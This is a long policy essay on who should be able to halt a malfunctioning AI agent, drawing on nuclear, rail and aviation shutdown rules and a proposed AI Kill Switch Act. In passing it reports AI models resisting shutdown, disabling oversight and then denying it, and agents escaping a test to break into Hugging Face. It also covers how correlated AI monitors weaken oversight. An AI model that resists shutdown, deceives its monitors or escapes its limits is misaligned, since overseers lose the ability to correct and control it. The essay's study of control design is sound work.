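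Agents are also easier to restart than DDoS sites. After the first wave of takedowns, the sites' operators needed a median of 19 hours to return, and they had to buy new domain names and tell their customers. A deployer with a copy of the program and an account at another hosting company could restart an agent within minutes. Blocking one server or account would achieve little unless other companies knew what to look for and were ready to block the next one.

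## How many parties should be able to order a stop, and on what evidence?

Every company that can block a faulty agent might also block a healthy one by mistake. Letting more parties each order a stop on their own makes missed stops rarer and false stops more common, and requiring those parties to agree does the opposite. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The threshold for one decision-maker

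Suppose a manager at the marketplace sees the café chain's agent ordering 40 cartons of cups every two minutes. The agent could be faulty, or the chain could be preparing for a festival. If the orders are genuine, blocking the account for an hour will cost the chain $1,000 in staff time and late deliveries. If the agent is faulty, the block will save the chain $24,000 by preventing 30 orders, a total of 1,200 cartons at $20 each.

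Call the cost of a false stop C, the harm that a stop would avert H, and the probability of a fault p. Blocking the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is the larger of the two, which means when

p > C / (C + H).

Here the threshold is 1,000 / 25,000, or 4%. The manager should block the account even if the orders are probably genuine.

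According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, doctors have reasoned this way since Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

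The formula gives a sensible answer only if C and H include everyone's costs. The packaging seller loses nothing from the waste, so if it counts only its own costs, H is zero and the threshold is 100%.

The harm from false stops is also easy to underestimate. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching material on industrial shutdown systems, points out that restarting brings its own dangers and that false stops make people lose confidence in the system. Staff who have dealt with three false stops may ignore the fourth alarm.

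### Five parties with the same power

Suppose five parties can each order a stop. For illustration, assume that each has a 90% chance of acting in a real emergency and a 2% chance of ordering a false stop in any month, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Who must order the stop | Chance of a false stop in a month | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 2% | 10% |
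| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any two of five | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 41% |

Suppose any one of five parties can stop the agent, and each independently has a 2% chance of ordering a false stop in a given month and a 10% chance of missing an emergency. The chance of at least one false stop in a month is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The chance that all five miss an emergency is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

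If all five must agree, they act in a real emergency with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and miss the other 41%.

If two parties must agree, one mistaken party cannot cause a false stop. The chance that at least one party is mistaken is 9.6%, and the chance that exactly one is mistaken is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%. The difference, about 0.4%, slightly overstates the chance of a false stop, because two parties could make their mistakes weeks apart. The parties miss an emergency if nobody acts or only one party does, which has a probability of 0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or about 0.05%.

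Whether to require two parties or three depends on C, H and how often emergencies happen. With the café chain's costs, two is better if a real emergency occurs more than about once in four years. Letting any one party stop the agent makes sense only for much greater dangers: with one real emergency a year, the harm averted would have to be more than 2,000 times the cost of a false stop. An agent that could shut down a city's water supply might meet that threshold, but one that orders cups falls far short of it.

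### The unilateralist's curse

The 9.6% figure is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. Each estimates the action's value with random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With four people and a p of 16%, that chance is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the action goes ahead if only the most optimistic person thinks it beneficial.

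A veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If all five parties had to agree to stop an agent, any one of them could block the stop, so they would miss 41% of emergencies.

In their model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. People who cannot communicate can also do better by requiring stronger evidence before they act alone, and the more of them there are, the stronger it should be. A party that wants to stop an agent should therefore ask why nobody else has. The others' inaction is a reason for doubt if they have seen the same evidence, but it means very little if they haven't, as might happen if only the cup maker sees the cartons piling up.

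Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice, since much progress has come from people who defied the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, highlights this concession. On June 27, a single OpenAI employee would have been right to halt the tests against the on-call staff's advice. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to have others review a stop soon after it begins, but a weaker reason to forbid anyone from starting one alone.

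### Two out of three

Nuclear engineers have long had to balance the same two mistakes, failing to stop a reactor when they should and stopping it when they don't need to. *Nuclear Safety and Reliability*, a set of course notes by Meneley (2003), explains that Canada's CANDU reactors use two-out-of-three voting in all their shutdown systems. Three separate channels monitor the reactor, and it shuts down when any two detect a problem. Letting any one channel shut it down would be more reliable at stopping the reactor, but engineers accept the lower reliability to avoid false stops, which reduce electricity production. They aim for fewer than one false stop a year.

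If k out of n parties must agree, they can still order a stop when n − k of them fail to act, and k − 1 of them can raise a false alarm without causing one. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one party failing to act in an emergency, or one raising a false alarm. If the marketplace, the café chain and the model provider voted this way, each catching 90% of emergencies and raising a false alarm in 2% of months as before, they would order a false stop in 0.1% of months and miss 2.8% of emergencies.

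CANDU's designers also try to make a broken component count as a vote to shut down. A marketplace could similarly count an unanswered call as agreement to a short pause if the chain's emergency contact did not respond within ten minutes. Perez writes that under old British railway rules, after a driver ran over a small explosive charge that warned of danger ahead, the absence of any further signal also meant danger. Silence should not count as agreement to a long shutdown, though, because an attacker could then win votes by jamming the phones.

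### Parties that make the same mistakes

The calculation for five parties assumes that they make mistakes independently. If they all always follow the same monitor, they act as a single party, with 2% false stops and 10% missed stops whichever rule they use.

Partial dependence also makes the rule much less reliable. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended assuming that 11–20% of dangerous hidden failures, depending on the equipment, share a cause with other failures, up from 5–7% in an earlier handbook. If 15% of each party's missed stops had a cause that affected all five parties at once, the two-out-of-five rule would miss about 1.5% of emergencies instead of 0.05%, and adding more parties would barely help.

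AI monitors may be much more alike than valves and gas detectors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4 independent judges by a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors.

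In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were together worth about two independent judges on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On one test, all nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on more than 99.9% of the items on which they all agreed.

Neither study asked models to decide whether to halt an agent, so the correlations could differ for that task. Even so, buying monitors from three AI companies is not enough to make three votes independent. The parties would probably do better to use different kinds of evidence. The marketplace could count orders with a simple program, the chain could have a person compare them with what its branches need, and the model provider could use an AI monitor. Reactor designers similarly require two shutdown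 systems that work in different ways.

### What should count as evidence

The evidence that triggers a stop can take several forms, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Trigger | In the cup example | Who can check it besides the firm responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Cartons pile up that nobody wants | Anyone who can see the damage, though they may not know its cause |
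| A fixed threshold | One account orders more than 80 cartons in a day | Anyone with the marketplace's order records |
| A pattern across many agents | 300 companies each raise their orders by half | Someone with records of all the agents |
| A firm's own report | The chain says its agent is working properly | Nobody, unless the firm shares the agent's records |

Visible harm needs the least expertise to recognise, but people may still fail to act on it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and became trapped. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

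A fixed threshold is the easiest trigger to check afterwards, because two people with the same records should get the same answer. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and US stock exchanges took several attempts to set theirs. People also have to interpret the resulting alarm correctly. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault that was mostly harmless. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

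Patterns are harder to detect because no single action looks wrong. A pattern can also develop within one agent as it drifts from its task in small steps. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. That is encouraging, but someone outside the firm would need the agent's records to repeat the check.

A firm's own report that nothing is wrong is the weakest evidence, yet many AI laws let the firm judge whether it must stop. A firm's admission that its agent is faulty deserves more trust, since it usually costs the firm money. A marketplace could therefore halt an agent as soon as the firm that deployed it asks, but should not let the firm's denial block a stop that other evidence supports. The agent's own account adds little. Perez cites tests in which models disabled their oversight and then denied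 doing so.

One party can report a danger and another can order the stop. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order it. Under a similar rule for agents, the cup maker could raise an alarm that the marketplace had to answer, but would have no power over the chain's account.

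### Checking who sent the order

If anyone can order a stop, some people will order one for fun or profit. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays. A fake stop order could do more damage, for instance if a company used it to halt a competitor's agents on the busiest day of the year.

The system that receives a stop order should check who sent it, whether that party has authority over this particular agent, and whether the order is new. Without the last check, an attacker could copy a valid order and send it again a month later. If two parties must approve a stop, each needs its own key so that one stolen key can't supply both approvals.

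The agent should not be the one to check whether a stop order is genuine, as the case of the copied display name showed. A clever enough message might also persuade an agent that a genuine order was fake. Firmer instructions are not a reliable fix. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

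Enforcement should be outside the agent too, in a service that refuses its requests or a server that stops its program. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, from the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), describes a type of US reactor in which the systems that run the reactor can receive readings from the protection system but cannot send signals back to it. Similarly, an agent could receive notice of a stop in time to finish a payment but have no way to change the stop.

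*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual off switch that would also cancel the credentials of an agent's sub-agents. The system would record when someone ordered the stop and when the agent stopped acting, so that others could measure the delay. The paper also describes Sentry, a hardware design from the chipmaker Nvidia that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area.

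A separate stop system still needs protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware meant to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

Strict checks can also cause missed stops, for example if the only person with the key is asleep. One compromise is to let an unverified warning trigger something minor, such as a call to the duty manager or a lower limit on orders, but require a verified instruction for a halt.

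### Should a short pause need less evidence?

A short pause usually deserves a lower threshold than a long shutdown because, as a stop gets longer, the losses it causes (C) often grow faster than the harm it prevents (H). If a stop half as long halved both, the threshold, C / (C + H), would stay the same.

An hour's block on the café chain had a threshold of 4%. Suppose the marketplace blocks the chain for a week, and the branches run short of supplies and lose $128,000. Without a block, somebody would have noticed a real fault by the end of the first eight-hour day, after $192,000 of waste, so the block can prevent at most that much harm. The threshold rises to 128,000 / (128,000 + 192,000), or 40%. A short pause also gives people time to find out whether a longer one is necessary.

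Waiting for agreement can also be expensive. If the marketplace needed half an hour to get a second party's consent, the faulty agent would place another 15 orders and waste $12,000. It would be better to let any one of the five parties start a one-hour pause, and to require a second party's consent only to extend it. The chance of a false pause would rise from 0.4% to 9.6% a month, but at $1,000 per false pause, this would add only about $92 to the average monthly cost. The faster response would be worth the added cost if a real emergency occurred more than about once in ten years.

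The pause should end automatically unless a second party confirms it, and whoever started it should not be able to renew it alone. Otherwise a series of one-hour pauses could become a week's shutdown on 4% evidence. US environmental law sets a similar limit. When there is no time to sue, the regulator can issue an emergency order by itself, but the order lasts no more than 60 days.

Some stops are harder to reverse than they look. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A small firm that relies on agents for most of its work might not survive a long shutdown, even if it were eventually allowed to restart.

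Even a brief pause should qualify for the lower threshold only if it leaves the agent in a safe state. For example, a block on new orders would qualify if the agent could still finish or cancel existing ones.

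## What can people harmed by an agent, or by a wrongful stop, demand?

The cup maker is turning customers away because its machines are busy making cups nobody wants, but it can only ask someone else to halt the café chain's agent. The café chain has a similar problem if the marketplace blocks its agent by mistake. AI laws give both companies few rights, though older rules for trains, copyright and aircraft suggest what further rights they could have.

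### Finding someone to ask

The cup maker, which knows only the wholesaler, first has to find out that an agent is involved, then whose it is and which company hosts it. The wholesaler could name the seller, the seller could name the marketplace, and the marketplace could name the chain, but any of them might withhold the name to protect a customer's privacy. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police learned whose agents they had dealt with because OpenAI and Anthropic told them.

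In almost all the AI laws and standards that Perez surveyed, the information that can lead to a stop comes from the regulated company, and a bystander's knowledge has no legal effect. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, which barely regulates an agent that buys cups. Some laws give more rights to people subject to automated decisions. From January 2027, for example, consumers in Colorado can ask for a human to review certain adverse decisions, such as a loan refusal. That right doesn't help a stranger who wants an agent to stop.

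The cup maker could also sue. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), but experts say that US law may not cover rogue agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify agents, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Victims can still sue for negligence, but American and English courts often reject such claims when the losses are purely financial, as the cup maker's are. Corporate liability also does not cover agents with no owner, according to Lopez's *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026).

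Courts can sometimes help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. In 2011 the English High Court ordered unidentified people to stop distributing intimate images from a woman's missing phone. Victims could also be allowed to go to a company that many others depend on. In 2014 the EU's top court held that people could ask Google to remove certain links from searches for their names, even if the linked page was lawful, so they no longer had to pursue every website separately. But as Perez notes, this leaves Google to weigh privacy against the public's interest in the information. A marketplace handling such complaints would likewise have to judge between a stranger and its own paying customers.

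### What an identifier would add

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running copy of an AI system. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to other information, such as the system's past incidents, the agent that started it and the name of the company that runs it.

In one of their examples, an agent that looks for things to recommend to its user starts spamming discussion forums because of a malfunction. The forums block it and use its ID to notify the company that runs it. After several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and can shut the agent down. Without an ID, a forum could cancel the agent's token or block its internet address, but the agent could still move to other forums. In the cup example, an ID would help the cup maker only if the seller's agent and the wholesaler's software passed it on with each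 booking.

An ID doesn't have to reveal the owner's name to everyone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper leaves open who may ask for the name and under what conditions. If only the police could ask, the cup maker left with surplus cups would have to persuade them that a crime had been committed.

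An attacker could also copy someone else's ID, so that the victim would accuse an innocent person. Digital signatures would make this harder, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues still warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

This scheme mostly doesn't cover self-hosted agents, which people run on their own machines, because it relies on a hosting company to attach the ID and respond to complaints. Online services could slow down or refuse agents without IDs, and an automated service could issue IDs to people who host their own agents. That would suit honest users, but a scammer could use services that don't ask for an ID, or borrow someone else's.

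### Reporting harm when nobody has to respond

Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose channels for people and agents to report harmful incidents. Such reports may be the only way to monitor self-hosted agents, because no hosting company can see what they do. But a victim may have little to report about an anonymous agent, and it isn't clear who should handle the report.

Several voluntary groups already collect reports of AI incidents. When Chan, Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025, nothing committed governments or companies to respond to those reports. California's SB 53 has since created a public reporting channel, but it covers only critical safety incidents and does not require officials to act on the reports.

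Victims may care more about undoing the damage than about stopping the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which would reverse an agent's actions much as a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. A rollback could cancel the chain's repeated orders, but it couldn't recover the board already made into printed cups. If rollbacks were free and easy, deployers might supervise their agents less carefully, so the paper suggests charging for them through insurance.

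Little of this was in place by late 2026. *AI Identity* found in April that no technical standard covered the whole process by which people delegate tasks to agents, and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, but its terms bind only those who accept them and give outsiders no way to find an agent's owner.

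### A button, an alarm or a recommendation

A victim who finds the right company still has to get it to act. Perez describes three ways older safety rules have given power to people at the scene.

Anyone near an escalator may press its red stop button, without training or permission. This works because the danger is usually visible and stopping is usually safe. But the sudden stop can injure riders, and it may be impossible to find out who pressed the button. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator.

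A passenger alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers can get off safely.

In 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, but nobody told them that staff had received it, and they could not open the doors. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out between the carriages and onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". Ten years later, at Clapham Common, about 100 passengers evacuated themselves from another train, and investigators thought a failure to learn from Holland Park might have contributed.

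Under California's refinery rule, any employee may give a warning, but the operator in charge decides whether to shut down. Federal law gives ordinary employees only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them.

There is a good reason to leave the order to someone who knows the system. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on a parked oil train above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, following the railway's instructions. That cut off the air supply to the brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

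A button would suit stops that affect almost nobody except the person pressing it. If an agent keeps phoning someone, that person should be able to block its calls without proving anything. The cup maker needs something more like the train alarm, because it can see the harm but doesn't know how to stop the chain's agent safely. The marketplace should have to acknowledge the warning, decide within a set time and explain its decision. If the cup maker hears nothing, it may resort to stopping its machines and breaking its contract.

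Each power also needs some protection against misuse. In 1933, the alarm handle on a London train carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Using a railway emergency system "without reasonable cause" is still an offence, a standard that should protect people who make an honest mistake. Staff can often question a passenger who pulls an alarm, but a marketplace may not know who sent a complaint. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that as agents get better at writing convincing reports, false ones may overwhelm the people who check them. They suggest linking each report to an identified person or company.

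### How people abuse a right to complain

In 1998, Congress created a system of copyright notices that lets private people get material taken off websites quickly, without a court order. A website that promptly removes the material named in a valid notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 created a similar process, which also requires no court order, for intimate images shared without consent.

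| | Copyright notices | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The copyright owner or a representative | The person in the image or a representative |
| Time limit for removal | Promptly | 48 hours |
| How the person who posted it can respond | With a counter-notice, after which the site normally restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | The Act provides no process |
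| Penalty for a false complaint | Damages, if the complainant knew it was false | None in the Act |
| Protection for a site that removes lawful material in good faith | Yes, if it notifies the user and handles any counter-notice properly | Yes |

In 2003, the voting-machine maker Diebold used copyright notices to try to remove leaked emails about problems with its machines. A federal court found that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000 in damages and costs. But proving what a complainant knew is hard, so the threat of damages does little to deter people who send careless complaints in bulk.

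The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts even more pressure on websites to remove material. A site risks punishment if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but not if it removes a lawful one in good faith. This imbalance is easier to defend for intimate images, which can spread widely within hours. A similar rule for agents would let a cup seller shut down a competitor's agent with one false complaint. The copyright process gives the accused party a chance to reply, but it can take two weeks, which is too long for a café chain that needs its agent to order milk.

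### Notice, reasons and a quick review

A company whose agent was stopped by mistake needs to know who stopped it and why. Perez proposes that emergency orders from public authorities state their reasons and expire after a short time unless the authority shows a new need. Affected parties should also get a prompt review.

European product law already provides some of this. When a national authority orders a correction or recall under the AI Act, it must state its exact grounds. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the decision, or a hearing soon afterwards if the matter is urgent. Anthropic's customers had no such process when they lost Fable, because the government never published its order.

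These rules apply to public authorities, so a company blocked by another company may have to go to court. In 2017, LinkedIn tried to block hiQ, a firm that copied data from LinkedIn's public profiles. hiQ won a temporary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a court found that LinkedIn's contractual ban on copying was enforceable, and hiQ agreed to stop. The courts never settled whether LinkedIn had a general right to block hiQ.

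Winning in court may not help much either. In 2010, a US trial court blocked the government's halt on deepwater drilling, and the government replaced it with a new one. The same court found the government in contempt and awarded the companies that had sued more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeals court overturned this because the original order covered only the first halt.

### Who should pay for a false stop?

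The best argument for protecting people who stop an agent in good faith is that they would otherwise wait too long. In the earlier example, blocking the café chain for an hour was worthwhile if the probability of a fault was above 4%.

Now suppose the marketplace must pay the chain $1,000 for a false stop but would itself lose only $250 in refunds if it let a faulty agent continue. If it considers only its own money, it should wait until the probability of a fault exceeds 1,000 / (1,000 + 250), or 80%. At any probability between 4% and 80%, it would save money by letting the agent continue and other people suffer the loss. The Texas grid operator's immunity from lawsuits avoids this problem.

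But with full immunity, the marketplace would pay nothing for a false stop, so it could block the chain on the slightest suspicion, or block a competitor's agent and call it a precaution. It would also have little reason to develop more precise ways to stop an agent. The chain would bear the whole cost of a stop made to protect others. Microsoft's takeover of No-IP's domains shows that even a well-meant stop can harm many innocent customers.

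In theory, making the marketplace liable for both kinds of mistake would return its threshold to 4%, because it would face the full $1,000 cost of a false stop and the full $24,000 cost of a missed fault. But after an agent is stopped, it may be impossible to prove whether it would have done any harm. A marketplace that had to pay for every missed fault might also refuse to admit any agents.

Existing law offers some compromises. A website's protection from liability for removing material after a copyright notice depends on treating its user fairly. A marketplace's immunity for blocking an agent could similarly depend on giving reasons and a quick review. US federal courts normally require a private party seeking a temporary order to provide money or a guarantee, which can compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful. A competitor that asked the marketplace to block an agent could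 also be required to leave a deposit.

All the marketplace's members could also pay into a fund that covered losses from good-faith mistakes, which would compensate the chain without blaming whoever stopped its agent. Using the earlier figures, if any one of five parties could start a pause and false pauses occurred in 9.6% of months, the fund would cost about $96 a month for a company like the chain. That seems affordable for one-hour pauses. A week's shutdown would cost the chain far more, so the fund would need a limit or a requirement for much better evidence before a long stop.

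### Restarting the Boeing 737 MAX

After a justified stop, the company that deployed the agent needs to know what it must do to restart it. Aviation has one of the clearest examples of such conditions.

The Boeing 737 MAX had its second fatal crash on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe's regulator followed on March 12, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had formally established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft in flight continue to their "soonest planned landing".

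The FAA didn't set a date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive listing the work each aircraft needed "before further flight". The problem involved flight-control software, a sensor, pilots' responses and the way the FAA had approved the design. Perez reports that the solution required new software, new training and another review of the design.

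The FAA also required evidence that the danger was gone before the return, but did not wait for the accident investigations to end. That evidence is a more useful test than a full history of what went wrong. But the test works only if the decision-makers understand the danger, and those at OpenAI did not when it restarted its tests on July 7.

The manufacturer did not decide when its own aircraft was safe. The FAA was not an ideal judge either, since it had approved the original design. Other countries' regulators made their own decisions, and Europe's cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA. An agent used in several countries could likewise need more than one approval, which would take longer but make a single regulator's mistake less dangerous.

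### Proving that an agent is safe to restart

Proving that a repair has worked may be harder for AI agents. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez points out that an outsider can't easily check such a statement, because a company can quickly copy a model or train it further until it is hard to recognise.

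A repair is better if outsiders can test it. For example, the café chain could run its agent in a copy of the marketplace and show that the agent no longer repeats an order when a seller answers "accepted". The test should also include answers the chain has not seen in advance, so that the chain can't pass by fixing only how the agent handles that one word.

An approval may not stay valid for long. A mechanic who inspects a repaired aircraft can expect it to stay much the same, but a model provider may replace the model behind an agent within months. The approval should therefore apply to a particular version, and a major change should require another test, though not necessarily another halt. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them new software, without taking any off the road.

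The chain has an interest in declaring its agent repaired too soon, and a marketplace that competes with the chain may want to keep the agent out. An independent tester could decide whether the agent met the conditions for its return, but this would help the chain only if the marketplace had to readmit an agent that passed. The marketplace should also set those conditions when it orders the stop, because otherwise it could add a new one each time the chain met the last. Anthropic could negotiate the conditions for Fable's return, but a small café chain would have much less power to negotiate.

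## Which ways of dividing the authority have been proposed, and what do critics say?

The café chain's repeated orders involve two agents, two models, a marketplace and a wholesaler. Most American bills on stopping AI would let somebody halt one developer's systems, which would cover only part of this arrangement. Academic proposals would cover more, but they are mostly outlines that leave open which agency would act and how fast.

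### Three American bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build an off switch but let them decide when to use it. Anthropic has been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would require the government to persuade a court before acting, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

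| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a stop | The secretary of homeland security | The developer | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who carries it out | The company that offers the system to others | The developer, and in some cases the operator of a computing cluster | The developer |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Conditions the developer sets in advance | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
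| Review | The secretary reconsiders, then a federal appeals court | None, because no official gives an order | The court decides before the stop |

SB 1047 defined a shutdown as covering the training of a model, the model itself and every modified version the developer controlled. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The AI Kill Switch Act also applies only to expensive models, though the secretary would have to update its definitions every year.

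### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would need the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

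The secretary may order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger, after deciding that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials must then verify that it has. This check would be useful, since OpenAI overlooked a running copy of its own model for nine days.

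There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

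Only the first requires harm. If an agent hid a single harmless action from a monitoring tool, the secretary could therefore gain power over a model used by millions of people, although shutting down the whole model would hardly be proportionate.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and must obey it in the meantime. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to the company's customers, so a café chain that lost its agent would at most receive a notice. An order has no time limit, and the bill does not specify what a company must show before it can restart.

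A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year from a system would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. One that earned more than $7.3 billion a year could cover the maximum daily fine out of revenue indefinitely, so the government might need to ask a court to enforce the order, which the bill allows.

Rep. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill might not have applied to the break-in that its sponsors cite. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, begins his argument for a kill switch with OpenAI's escaped agents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A draft dated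 July 13, three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public, already had the exception for tests, so the drafters probably did not have such a case in mind. Lawyers could argue that the exception no longer applies once the agents reach the open internet, but it would be better to settle this in the bill.

The revenue rule may leave another gap if each new model counts as a separate system. A model released in June would then have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so the secretary could not order a stop until at least the following January. The yearly update of definitions could fix this.

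In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

### Unclear triggers and political misuse

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use it and lists possible measures. Their criticism is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because the bill never defines an unintended goal. Models often do things that their developers did not intend, and most of these are trivial.

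A vague trigger matters more if the government might use it against companies it dislikes. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order restricting foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export controls in an unprecedented way and worried developers and their customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. The secretary must consult two other officials, but this is a weak safeguard because all three serve the same president. The secretary must also report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

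Lieu, who supports the kill switch bill, says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) that advanced models are already hacking other companies without permission. Moran, another supporter, is quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office) as saying that AI should keep advancing but people must keep the ability to control it.

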